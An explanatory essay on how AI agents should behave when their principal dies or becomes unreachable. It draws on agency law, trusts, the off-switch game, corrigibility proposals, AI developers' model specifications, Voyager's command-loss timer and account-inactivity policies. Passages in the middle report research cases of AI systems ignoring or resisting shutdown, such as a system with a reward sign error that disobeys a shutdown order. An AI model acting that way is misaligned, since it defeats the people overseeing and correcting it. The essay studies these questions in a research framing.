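# How AI agents should act for people who are dead or permanently unreachable

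## What does an agent lose when its principal can no longer be asked?

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Lawyers and people who hold a power of attorney are agents. The term also applies, more loosely, to an AI agent, a software system that plans and acts by itself, sending messages or moving money for the person or organisation that set it to work. Much of what an agent does rests on standing instructions, which the principal wrote or said in advance to govern the agent's later actions.

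Agents sometimes outlast their principals. People die, lose the capacity to decide, or disappear, and companies and charities dissolve. The law has dealt with this for centuries through wills, trusts and, more recently, advance directives (instructions about medical care written for a time when their author can no longer decide). The problem is newer for AI agents, which keep running after their owners are gone for as long as something pays for the computing. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) sketch a speculative design that does this deliberately, in which an AI agent with its own funds carries out a dead person's will and no custodian can override it. The fictional scenario in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes an agent that outlasts its principal by accident, and an heir complains that it has not noticed their father's death.

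Most methods for keeping AI agents aligned with what their principals want assume that the principal can answer questions, change the instructions and switch the system off. When the principal can no longer do these things, the agent has only its existing instructions, which don't cover every situation.

### Why no instruction covers every case

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines an agent as one who acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that the principal can give further instructions at any time, and that the agent must interpret all instructions as it reasonably believes the principal would wish at the moment of acting. The law therefore allows for gaps in instructions, which the agent is expected to fill based on a living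 person's present wishes.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an everyday example of a gap in a principal's instructions. A principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend at most $100 and get it there by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and another, less reliable, charges $75. The principal has not said which to use. Agency law gives the agent implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require, so it can probably choose the $95 carrier. An agent that spends $150 exceeds its authority and may owe the extra $50.

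Economists call a contract incomplete when it has no terms for some future situations. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, since nobody foresees everything and spelling out each remote case takes more effort than it is worth. They still work because courts supply implied terms and both sides rely on shared custom for what is left unsaid. Instructions to an AI agent have the same gaps, and so does a reward function, the numerical score that a system learns to pursue. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes misalignment to the fact that nobody can write down in advance a reward function that gives the right incentives in every situation. A human contractor can draw on law and custom to fill the gaps, but an AI agent can do so only as far as its makers have taught it to fill them the way a court or a sensible colleague would.

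Contracting parties can also ask each other what they meant when their contract is unclear, which is easier than relying on the surrounding law and custom. An agent whose principal is gone has to rely on law and custom alone.

### Clarification, revision and supervision

Asking a principal serves several purposes. Suppose a photographer leaves an AI agent in charge of her archive, with standing instructions to keep the website online, license pictures to anyone who will treat the people in them with respect, and send the income to her local library. Two years after she dies, a funeral insurer wants to use her portrait of a fisherman in an advertisement.

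While the principal was alive, the agent could have asked her whether an advertisement counted as respect and had an answer in a minute. This is clarification, in which the principal explains what an existing instruction means.

Now suppose the fisherman's daughter had written to ask that the portrait come down, and the photographer would have agreed. Even a perceptive reading of the original instructions would not lead the agent to take it down, because the photographer did not want that when she wrote them. She would have had to revise them. An agent can lose the possibility of revision even if it understands its instructions perfectly.

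Finally, the agent loses supervision, because the principal can no longer watch, correct or stop it. Supervision catches mistakes that the agent does not know it is making, and these can pile up over a long unsupervised run. Suppose the agent has been sending the fees to a library of the same name in another county. It has no doubts about the payments and so would never have asked about them, which means that someone had to look at the accounts to find the mistake. Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", a definition that *Human Control* (2023) takes from earlier work. Even a perfectly corrigible agent will go on paying the wrong library if nobody is left to correct it.

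### What an answer is worth

The off-switch game puts a number on being able to ask. An AI agent is considering some act whose value to the principal is U. The principal knows U and the agent does not, though it has a fair idea of the odds. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth the average value of the act, E[U].
- It can stop, which is worth 0.
- It can defer: propose the act and wait. An informed principal lets the act go ahead when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

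max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either acting or stopping. It is strictly larger than both if the agent thinks U could be positive or negative. In the case of the fisherman's portrait, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the photographer would have been glad of the licence (+10) and a 0.4 chance that she would have hated it (−10).

| Option | If U = +10 (probability 0.6) | If U = −10 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
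|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

While the photographer is alive, the agent defers to her, for an expected value of 6. Once she is dead, its best option is to act, which has an expected value of 2. The difference of 4 is the expected harm (0.4 × 10) that she would have prevented.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative, which they write as Δ, is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases and the expected harm from the bad ones. Here that is the smaller of 6 and 4. The loss shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If the chance of approval were 0.95, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5, so the loss from her death would be only 0.5. At even odds it would be 5. At 0.4 the agent does best to stop, but the loss is still 4, because good licences are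 never granted.

### What the result assumes

The largest assumption is that the principal judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler is present and could press an off switch, but nobody would want the car to give the toddler one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes the same point with a proof that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human giving the orders is rational.

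Suppose that in the example above the person answering is right with probability r, whatever the right answer is. Deferring is then worth 6r − 4(1 − r), or 10r − 4. This is 6 with a perfect judge and falls to 2, no better than acting alone, when r is 0.6. The same formula applies to any source of answers, so a friend, a relative or a box of old letters that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would be worth 4, recovering half of the value lost when the photographer died. "The Off-Switch Game" leaves such sources out, and lists as a limitation that the human at the switch is the only source of information about U.

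An answer that has nothing to do with U is worse than no answer. If someone approves requests at random with probability q, deferring is worth 2q, which at a coin toss is 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a switch tripped by lightning. For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. If the person at the switch knows nothing of what the principal wanted, s is zero and only the negative term is left. This matters a good deal for agents that outlive their principals. An agent built on this reasoning leaves its off switch alone because it expects the person pressing it to know what the principal wants. Once the principal is dead, a stranger's hand on the switch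 is lightning, and the argument for leaving the switch alone has gone.

The agent's uncertainty must also be real and accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function, so that it scores a disaster as a success. In half of those cases, the system ignores an order to shut down and the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, in a game where nobody can gain more than 2. If the system is wired to obey the shutdown order whatever it believes, the human can secure an average of 0.9, though the problem returns in a variant where the system can bypass the switch. The wired switch protects the principal against the agent's own mistakes, of the wrong-library kind, but only while someone is there to give the order. The figure of 4 doesn't include that protection, so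 it probably understates what an agent of doubtful design loses.

The figure is lower under other assumptions. The game supposes that the principal knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants some files deleted and knows which version of the operating system she is running, while the agent knows only which version its code fits. If the agent always asks, their expected payoff is 1. If it runs the older type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type, which can crash the machine, their expected payoff is 1.75. An agent that already knows everything the principal knows never needs to ask. So when a principal can no longer be asked, the agent loses whatever she knew that it did not. It loses nothing it needs to choose the picture's file format,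 but it may lose nearly everything it needs to judge how she felt about funeral insurers.

Asking also carries no penalty in the game. If each question reduced the payoff by 4 because of the photographer's time and irritation, deferring would no longer have an advantage, and the agent would lose nothing on this request when she died. The game also has only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, at each of which the AI system either acts or asks, and learns when asking is worthwhile. Over many steps, one answer can also settle later cases. Once the photographer has ruled on one advertisement, the agent more or less knows her ruling on the next fifty. The total loss from her permanent absence therefore depends on how similar the later cases are and how many of them she settled before she died.

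### Four kinds of absence

Death ends all three services at once. From then on, the agent can learn about the photographer's wishes only from records and other people.

A principal permanently incapacitated by advanced dementia or a severe brain injury may still talk, sign things and press buttons. The agent may get answers, but like a toddler's, they may be too unreliable to help. The principal also still experiences the effects of the agent's decisions, which can make their life better or worse.

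A principal who is permanently out of contact may still be alive and mentally capable. She may be missing, or she may have lost the credentials the agent uses to recognise her. If she changes her mind, the agent can't tell that her recorded wishes are out of date. Unlike a dead principal, she might also come back, and in most such cases "permanent" is a guess.

When an organisation dissolves, the people who ran it are usually still alive. A charity's former directors may remember exactly what they meant by an instruction and so can still clarify it to some extent, but they no longer hold the office that let them change it or hold the agent to account. Whether an agent keeps its legal authority after any of these events is a separate matter from whether anyone can still answer its questions.

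### The legal roles

DeMott distinguishes an agent, who acts as an extension of a principal still in control, from other fiduciaries (people bound by a duty of loyalty) who act as substitutes and use their own judgement for someone's benefit. The roles the law has developed for representing absent people include both kinds.

| Role | What the holder may do | When the role usually begins |
|---|---|---|
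| Agent under a power of attorney | Handle the principal's property and affairs within the written grant | On signing, or later if the document says so |
| Executor | Collect a dead person's property, pay the debts and carry out the will under court supervision | After the death, once a court confirms the appointment |
| Trustee | Manage property that a settlor has handed over, for a beneficiary or a charitable purpose | When the settlor transfers the property, in life or by will |
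| Medical proxy | Accept or refuse treatment on a patient's behalf | When the patient can no longer decide |

Of the four, only a power of attorney creates an agent in the strict sense, and legislatures have extended it to cover incapacity. The Colorado General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2009) calls a power "durable" if the principal's incapacity does not end it. Commentary on the uniform act published by the Iowa Legislature explains that a power is now durable unless the document expressly says otherwise.

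All of these roles were developed for people, whom a court can order to pay or remove from the job. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law disciplines people partly through the threat of liability, which software does not face. An executor who pays the wrong library may have to repay the money. If the photographer's AI agent makes the same mistake, someone else has to bear the loss, and the photographer is no longer there to notice it.

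## Does the agent's authority end when the principal dies?

Under the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many former British territories, an agent's authority ends when the principal dies, because an agent acts under the principal's control and a dead person can't exercise any. The photographer's death also transfers her money and pictures to her estate, from which an executor pays her creditors and then her heirs. An agent that keeps spending after she dies is therefore spending their money.

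This rule doesn't fit software neatly, because the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The photographer's AI agent therefore never had any legal authority of its own, and her death ended her ability to act through it. The practical result is much the same as for a human agent, and a licence the AI agent grants after her death is doubtful unless her executor adopts it.

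### Hunt's ships

The leading American case is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1823. Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt and, as security, gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's share in a ship. He later borrowed another $700 and gave Hunt a similar power over a second ship. Within months he died insolvent. When Hunt tried to sell the ships, the estate's administrators objected, and Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that the power had ended when Rousmanier died. He reasoned that Hunt could sell only in Rousmanier's name, and that it was absurd for a dead man to convey a ship.

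Marshall recognised one exception, for a "power coupled with an interest". If Hunt had held a share of the ships themselves, for instance through a mortgage, he could have sold them in his own name even after Rousmanier died. A claim on the money from a sale was not enough. Hunt and Rousmanier had considered a mortgage, but their lawyer told them that the power would do just as well. In 1828 the Court refused to grant Hunt relief for having followed this advice.

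The current Restatement has a wider exception, for powers that secure a debt or protect a title, and Hunt would probably do better under it. Under either version, the power survives because it exists for the holder's benefit, so the holder is not acting for the dead person. An AI agent can't use the exception, since software owns nothing and nobody owes it money. The company that runs the agent might be able to use it if the principal had pledged property to the company.

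### Acting before the news arrives

Under older cases, the agent's authority ended at the moment of death, whether or not anyone knew. In *Blades v. Free*, an English case of 1829, a man went abroad, leaving behind a woman he had lived with as his wife. A tradesman kept supplying her after the man died but before the news reached England. The court held that the man's executor did not have to pay.

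Section 3.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* gives more protection to people who don't know the principal has died. The death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it, and affects an outsider who deals with the agent only once the outsider has notice too. So if the photographer's agent pays the library on the morning after her death, before anyone has told the agent, the payment is valid. If the principal is an organisation, the agent's authority ends when the organisation ceases to exist or begins winding up, unless other law provides differently.

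Notice is broader than knowledge because it includes facts that a person has reason to know. An agent with access to the photographer's inbox might have notice as soon as a message about her funeral arrives, even if it hasn't concluded from the message that she is dead. Under this rule, an agent can't keep its authority by leaving messages unread.

An agent's authority used to end when the principal became incapacitated, as well as at death, so a power of attorney lapsed just when its maker most needed it. Virginia changed this in 1954 by allowing durable powers of attorney, which survive incapacity, and every other American state later did the same. Durable powers still end at death. The only exception under the uniform act is that an agent who acts in good faith without knowing of the death binds the estate.

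Incapacity and death call for different treatment because a woman with dementia still owns her property and needs someone to manage it, while after her death an executor does that. If her agent could also keep giving her property away after she died, the agent could override her will without witnesses or a court. However, ending the agent's authority at death leaves a gap before the executor takes office, which can last for weeks or months.

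### Germany and France

German law presumes the opposite. Under section 672 of the Civil Code, in case of doubt, a mandate (a contract to handle someone's affairs) continues after the person who gave it dies or loses capacity. The agent's power to deal with outsiders normally lasts as long as the mandate does.

Under German law, heirs take over the dead person's legal position immediately. If an agent's mandate survives the death, the heirs become the agent's new principals and can revoke the mandate, so the dead person has less control than it may seem. But the heirs may not know that the mandate exists. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1994 that a bank should carry out such an agent's instructions without waiting for the heirs to approve, unless the agent is plainly abusing the power. The heirs may therefore learn about the agent only after the agent has moved the money.

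Section 672 also covers a mandate that ends at death because the principal wanted it to. If delay would be dangerous, the agent must keep acting until the heirs can make other arrangements.

In France, as under the common law, an agent's mandate ends when the principal dies. But article 1991 of the Civil Code requires the agent to finish business begun before the death if delay would be dangerous. This duty is narrower than the German rule because it covers only what the agent had started. An agent who abandons urgent, unfinished work may have to pay for the damage.

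Since 2007, French law has also let people appoint someone in advance to manage some or all of their estate for the heirs after they die. The appointment requires a notary and a serious and legitimate reason, such as a business that the heirs can't run. It normally lasts up to two years, but a court can extend it.

### Why a trust survives its maker

A trust outlives the settlor because the settlor has given the property away. If the photographer transfers her archive to a trustee, he becomes its legal owner and licenses the pictures in his own name, without needing her continued consent. He owes his duties to the library, which can take him to court if he neglects them, and a court can appoint someone else if he dies. An agent doesn't own the property and needs the principal's consent throughout. Hunt lost because he had accepted an agent's position when he could have had one closer to an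 owner's.

An AI agent can't be a trustee either, because it can't own property. But a trustee can use an AI agent and be its principal, so when the photographer dies there is still someone to answer questions, change the instructions and check the accounts. This is probably the easiest solution for people who plan ahead, although the trustee may know much less than the photographer did about what she wanted.

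### The case for shutting down

Some alignment researchers have reached a rule close to the common-law one through different reasoning. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose overriding objective is "empowering designated human principals to guide, correct, and control them". Such a system would have no other basic goal and would do anything else only because its principal had asked.

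According to Max Harms, who developed the proposal, such an agent would respond to its principal's death by writing a note explaining that it no longer had a principal, in case it was wrong about the death. It would finish its current order in the most straightforward way and then go dormant. It would do the same if the principal had been missing for a long time without explanation. If the principal had named a successor, the agent would answer to that person instead.

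Harms argues that the agent should regard itself as a flawed tool and act so that its principal can find and repair the flaws. After the principal dies, nobody can do this, so any mistake the agent makes will go uncorrected. Having no principal may also mean that something has gone wrong. Harms imagines an AI system that believes its principal is the human who generated its training data, then finds that no living person fits the description. The system shuts down because it suspects an error.

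That suspicion is reasonable for a system that has misidentified its principal. It applies less to the photographer's agent, which has correctly identified its principal and the reason she no longer answers. Her agent would have to shut down for the other reason, that nobody can catch its mistakes.

Harms has low confidence in this prediction and considers identifying the principal one of the weaker parts of his strategy. He thinks some mistakes about who the principal is could be catastrophic in a system that is not already fully corrigible. For example, a system that took its principal to be some future, wiser version of a person might resist when the actual person tried to switch it off. He also takes seriously the objection that training an AI system to be good at its tasks teaches it to protect itself and keep going, which works against any disposition to shut down. In an interview with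 Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he called the whole agenda "extremely dangerous" and argued that it would be much wiser to slow down research on AI capabilities, if that is possible.

His advice conflicts with the arithmetic of the off-switch game. In the fisherman's portrait case, acting was still worth 2 after the photographer's death, and stopping was worth 0. Harms considers a similar bet: an irreversible action with a 60 per cent chance of gaining the principal 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, with no time to ask. The expected value of acting is 20, but he thinks that a corrigible agent should still decline, and that a well-designed one might not even do the calculation.

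The two can be reconciled if the agent has some doubt about itself. Suppose there is a chance e that the agent has a hidden fault which the photographer would have caught, and that acting with this fault costs her L. Acting is then worth

2(1 − e) − eL

Stopping is better once e is above about 17 per cent if L is 10, or above 2 per cent if L is 100. So Harms's rule makes good sense for an agent that could empty a bank account or delete an archive, but much less for one that can only license pictures one at a time for small fees. It also makes more sense the longer the agent will run, because an uncorrected fault has more time to do damage.

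### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf Claude should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products.

If the photographer was a user, the operator and Anthropic can still correct the agent or shut it down after her death. But they can't tell it what she meant by "respect", and they probably don't know that she has died or that her agent is still running.

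The constitution does cover a breakdown in the chain of instruction. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised the chain, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. Anthropic wants Claude either to work under legitimate oversight or to avoid exerting influence, which is close to what Harms recommends.

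But this rule is about illegitimate control, and a user who dies has not compromised anything. The constitution's guidance on long-running work fits her case better. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or at least seek human attention before continuing. An agent working in a dead woman's archive could reasonably do either, but the guidance was clearly written for forgotten tasks, and an estate involves other people's property and debts.

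OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A user's instruction stops applying if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if the model suspects that it is a mistake. The user's death is not one of these conditions. Read literally, the *Model Spec* would therefore leave the photographer's last instructions in force for ever, because she will never send a message to replace them.

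The same edition had a way round this problem, though OpenAI may not have had dead users in mind. An AI agent with a lot of autonomy had to work within an agreed scope, which set the sub-goals it could pursue, the side effects it could cause and when it had to stop and ask. Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer, and when it ran out, the agent had to wind up its work unless the user renewed the authorisation. A dead user can't renew anything, so the agent would stop without having to learn of the death. The weakness is that it would also stop if the timer ran out while a user was in hospital for a month and unable to renew.

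OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions leave a gap, but must still respect what people intend and accept human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that limits this judgement. A model may help users to reflect, but should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" already made. This means the model should ask a user who is alive, and it would seem to prevent an agent whose user has died from giving itself new powers on the grounds that she would surely have agreed.

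The new edition also has an example, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. This standing permission depends on the user being alive to answer. If the photographer's storage company changed banks after her death, the agent would have nobody to check with. It might send her heirs' money to a fraudster if it paid, or lose the archive if it didn't.

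Neither document specifies what happens to a user's instructions when the user dies. An operator who wants a rule has to supply one, for example by stating in the agent's instructions that an executor with proof of appointment can take over and that permission to spend ends on a given date. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### What stopping costs

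The calculation above set the value of stopping at zero, which is often wrong. If stopping causes a loss of C, the agent should stop only when acting is worth less than −C. With L at 100 and C at 5, stopping becomes the better choice when the chance of a hidden fault exceeds about 7 per cent, rather than 2 per cent.

Shutting the agent down when the photographer dies can harm people in the middle of a transaction. Suppose a customer has paid her for a print and the agent has not yet ordered the courier. If the agent shuts down, he has neither the print nor his money, and may decide that a claim against her estate isn't worth the trouble. Dependants can lose more. If the agent pays a carer for the photographer's disabled brother every Friday and shuts down on a Thursday, the brother may be without care that weekend, long before an executor has taken office.

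In safety-critical work, an abrupt stop can kill people. Harms gives the example of an AI system repairing a spaceship's life support when the captain tells it to deactivate. If it obeyed instantly, the crew could suffocate. He thinks a corrigible system would point out the problem and offer to put the equipment back together before shutting down. This works because the captain is there to accept the offer. If the captain has died, the system has to recognize without being told that it should finish the repair before shutting down.

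Stopping can also be irreversible. If the agent stops paying for storage, the company will eventually delete the photographs, and no executor can bring them back. Writing about living users, Askell and colleagues similarly reject the idea that being unhelpful is automatically safe.

But an agent can nearly always find something it has left unfinished. If any open task is a reason to continue, an agent that manages a business will never stop, and an agent with a hidden fault can give the same reason for continuing as a sound one. Finishing a transaction can also harm people the agent doesn't know about. Rousmanier also owed money to others when he died, and the rule that took away Hunt's security left the ships for all the creditors to share. An AI agent that pays the bills it knows about may be taking money from creditors with an equal or better claim.

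### Preserving, finishing and handing over

The German and French rules suggest a middle course. An agent with good evidence that its principal has died should take on no new business. It should keep the property as it found it and complete only tasks where delay would do serious harm. It should then hand everything over to whoever has the right to decide, and shut down.

For the photographer's agent, this would mean paying for storage and keeping a backup. It would send the print to the customer who paid for it, and keep paying the brother's carer while it looks for someone to take over. It would stop sending income to the library and hold the money for the executor, who can pay it out later if the library is entitled to it. It would also write an account of what it had done since the death and what remained unfinished, including any access details the executor needs.

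The funeral insurer's request is new business, so the agent would reply that the photographer has died and that her executor will decide. Even by the off-switch game's payoffs, this is usually better than acting alone. An executor who judged her wishes correctly 80 per cent of the time would make the decision worth 4, compared with 2 if the agent acted alone. If the offer will lapse without a quick answer, and p is the chance that such an executor replies in time, then waiting is worth 4p, and the agent should wait if p is more than one half. If the insurer is in no hurry, p is close to 1 and the agent has little reason to act alone.

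American law partly allows this approach, although it has no general rule like the French one. A court can appoint a special administrator to protect an estate before the executor takes office. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that some states have adopted, an executor can also approve other people's earlier acts if those acts would have been proper for an executor. Paying for storage would probably qualify, but granting a perpetual licence to a funeral insurer might not. Because the agent can't be sure in advance that the executor will approve anything, it should keep its spending small and easy to explain.

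Urgency is the hardest part to define. A workable test is whether waiting until an executor is likely to arrive would cause a serious, irreversible loss. Paying the carer's wages passes this test, but making the library's quarterly payment does not. The agent still judges whether its own actions pass, with nobody watching, so a spending limit and an end date that it can't extend would be sensible additions.

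If no executor ever appears, it is hard to choose a date for the agent's authority to end. The agent could keep paying for storage for thirty years and call it all preservation, but by then it would be running the archive. If it stops paying after two years, the pictures are lost. The photographer could have settled this with a sentence in her instructions or, better, by naming someone to take over.

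## How can an agent tell that its principal is gone for good?

An agent can hand over to an executor only if it learns that its principal has died. If nobody tells the photographer's agent, the first sign will be that she stops replying. She might also stop replying because she is in hospital, travelling, tired of the project or locked out of her account.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Consider an invented example. A company runs agents for 100,000 people. In any month 0.1 per cent of them die, and 1 per cent of the living happen to send their agent nothing. At the end of the month there are 1,099 silent users, of whom 100 are dead and 999 alive (treating every death as if it came on the first of the month). For an agent with a silent user, Bayes' rule gives

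P(dead | silent) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The silence has made death about ninety times as likely as before, but ten out of eleven silent users are still alive.

If living people went silent at random each month, the chance that a user was dead after two silent months would be 91 per cent. But the usual reasons for silence, such as long illness or prison, tend to last. If half of the living users who are silent one month are also silent the next, the chance that a user is dead is only 17 per cent after two silent months and 77 per cent after six. An agent rarely has enough history with one person to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

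An agent can find out whether she is dead faster by trying to reach her than by waiting. If a living user who has gone quiet would answer a phone call 80 per cent of the time, one unanswered call after the first silent month raises the probability that she is dead from 9 per cent to about a third. A call to her second phone adds less, because someone who can't answer one phone often can't answer another. The agent learns more by asking someone else, such as a relative or the library that receives her income.

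### What each mistake costs

The agent can treat its principal as dead while she is still alive, or keep working as if she were alive after she has died. The first mistake is usually worse if the agent acts on it fully, since it might send her heirs her private letters. The table gives invented figures for the harm from three courses of action after a month without word from her.

| Action | Cost if she is alive | Cost if she is dead | Expected cost at a 9% chance of death |
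|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Pause | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Hand everything to a successor | 100 | 0 | 91 |

With these figures, pausing becomes better than carrying on once the chance of death passes about 5 per cent. Handing over becomes better than pausing only above 98 per cent, so even six months of silence would not justify it. Different figures would move both thresholds, but the gap between them will be wide whenever a pause does little harm and a handover is hard to reverse. A pause does more harm the longer it lasts, so the agent should use the time to look for better evidence.

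Spacecraft engineers call a similar state "safing". According to NASA's design guide *Fault Protection*, the spacecraft normally stops its stored sequence of commands, switches off equipment it doesn't need and keeps a channel open for instructions from the ground. The photographer's agent could limit itself to preservation and urgent payments, as it would after a confirmed death, while watching every channel she might use to get in touch.

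### How institutions decide

Institutions that face this problem differ mainly in how long they wait and in how much they do afterwards.

| Procedure | Trigger | Waiting period | Default action | Can a returning principal undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death certificate | A doctor or coroner certifies the death | None | The estate goes to an executor | The record, yes; the property, not always |
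| Presumption of death | Long, unexplained absence | Often five or seven years | A court declares the person dead and heirs inherit | Partly, and sometimes only within a time limit |
| Voyager's command-loss timer | No command arrives from Earth | Six weeks, then about 24 weeks of repair attempts | A reduced mission continues | Yes, if a command arrives during the repair attempts |
| Letters of last resort | The submarine loses contact and other checks fail | Secret, reportedly a few days | The commander follows the prime minister's letter | Not after a missile launch |
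| Google's inactive-account plan | No activity on the account | 3 to 18 months, at the owner's choice | Contacts receive a notice and any data the owner chose to share | The account, yes; the disclosure, no |
| Apple's legacy contact | Access key and death certificate | None beyond Apple's review | The contact gets access and the original account stops working | Apple gives no procedure |
| Facebook's memorial accounts | A report with proof of death | None beyond Facebook's review | A memorial page, or deletion if the owner chose it | A memorial page, yes; deletion, no |

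### Death certificates and missing people

A death certificate is the best evidence an agent is likely to get, but the agent should confirm it with the issuing office because a scan is easy to forge.

If there is no body, a court may have to decide whether the person is dead. The common law presumed people dead after seven years if those who would normally have heard from them had heard nothing. England and Wales still use seven years, while the Uniform Probate Code uses five and requires a diligent search. Courts can declare someone dead sooner if there is good evidence of death, such as a passenger list from a crashed plane.

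Once someone has been missing for 90 days, a court in England and Wales can appoint a guardian to manage her property in her interests. The guardian has to give it back if she returns, so this is close to the reversible pause in the example above. It takes years before the property can pass to anyone else.

Some people come back even after the longer wait. Donald Miller of Ohio disappeared in 1986, and a court declared him dead in 1994. He asked the court to reverse the ruling in 2013, but the judge refused because Ohio law allowed only three years for such a request. English law lets a returning person have the declaration revoked at any time, but after five years a court will normally leave the property with its new owners. These limits protect heirs who have spent the money in good faith, but they hurt people who return after the deadline.

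### Voyager's timer

The two Voyager spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1977, take instructions from Earth but have to be able to continue without them. *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, a project page from 1997, explains that every command resets a timer to six weeks. If the timer runs out, the onboard computer switches between spare pieces of receiving equipment in case one has failed. Any command that gets through ends the search and leaves the working equipment in place. After four unsuccessful rounds, the search ends for good, and a backup program takes over and keeps collecting and transmitting basic scientific data for as long as the spacecraft works. In *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, Matsumoto (2016) reports that engineers try to send a command every week, and that neither spacecraft had ever needed its backup program.

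Under this design, a spacecraft that stops receiving commands first checks itself for a fault. An AI agent should do the same, since an expired password or an overactive spam filter can cut it off from a principal who writes to it every day. The principal can also cause the fault. Universe Today explains that in 2023 controllers sent Voyager 2 commands that accidentally pointed its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was due to correct its aim automatically on 15 October, but controllers regained contact in August, Michigan Public (2023) reported.

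The engineers also learned that stopping to wait for help works only if help will come soon. After certain computer errors, a Voyager spacecraft used to halt until ground controllers responded. Matsumoto considers this ideal for the early mission but impractical later, when a signal's round trip took more than a day and the staff had shrunk from about 50 to 12. The team therefore wrote software that restarts critical functions automatically, and it worked when Voyager 1 needed it in 2014. A paused AI agent may also go months without anyone checking on it, so essential payments have to continue automatically during the pause.

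### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board. A commander can listen for signals but can't radio out to ask whether anyone is alive. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, *Today*, has gone silent for several days. The historian Peter Hennessy, quoted in The Independent, called the number of days "highly secret", while Business Insider gives his figure as three days in a row. Outsiders can't check much of this. Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*, a study of British nuclear command, reports that every part of the current arrangements was classified until the government released some details for a BBC programme in 2008.

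Radio silence can also have ordinary causes. According to Forces News, submarines reportedly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. Waiting several days guards against this kind of error, as does checking other signals that a power cut would not affect. But the wait can't be very long, because the letters exist partly to deter an attack, and a threat to retaliate in seven years would not do that.

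According to UK Defence Journal, the options in the letters include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving the decision to the commander. In *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, Pashby quotes a 2016 newspaper report that they also include sailing to Australia or coming under American command "if it is still there". The American option names a successor principal and allows that the successor may also be gone. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told Pashby that it held no documents showing whether these were the options.

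One advantage the letters have over most people's standing instructions is that they don't get very old. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, and the next prime minister writes new ones.

### Inactive accounts and legacy contacts

Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* describes a tool that shares data with up to ten chosen people when an account becomes inactive. Google checks for sign-ins, Gmail use, recent activity and signals from Android phones. The owner chooses how long Google waits, from 3 to 18 months according to the Digital Death Directory, a guide hosted by the University of Manitoba. Google's *Updating our inactive account policies* says the company will send several notifications before it acts. An owner who returns after Google has acted can reactivate the account, but Zeltser advises assuming that the contacts have already downloaded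 the data.

If the owner has made no plan, Google may delete the account after two years without use. It suggests that people suspend their accounts before a military tour, a prison sentence or a religious pilgrimage, any of which can keep a living person silent for a long time.

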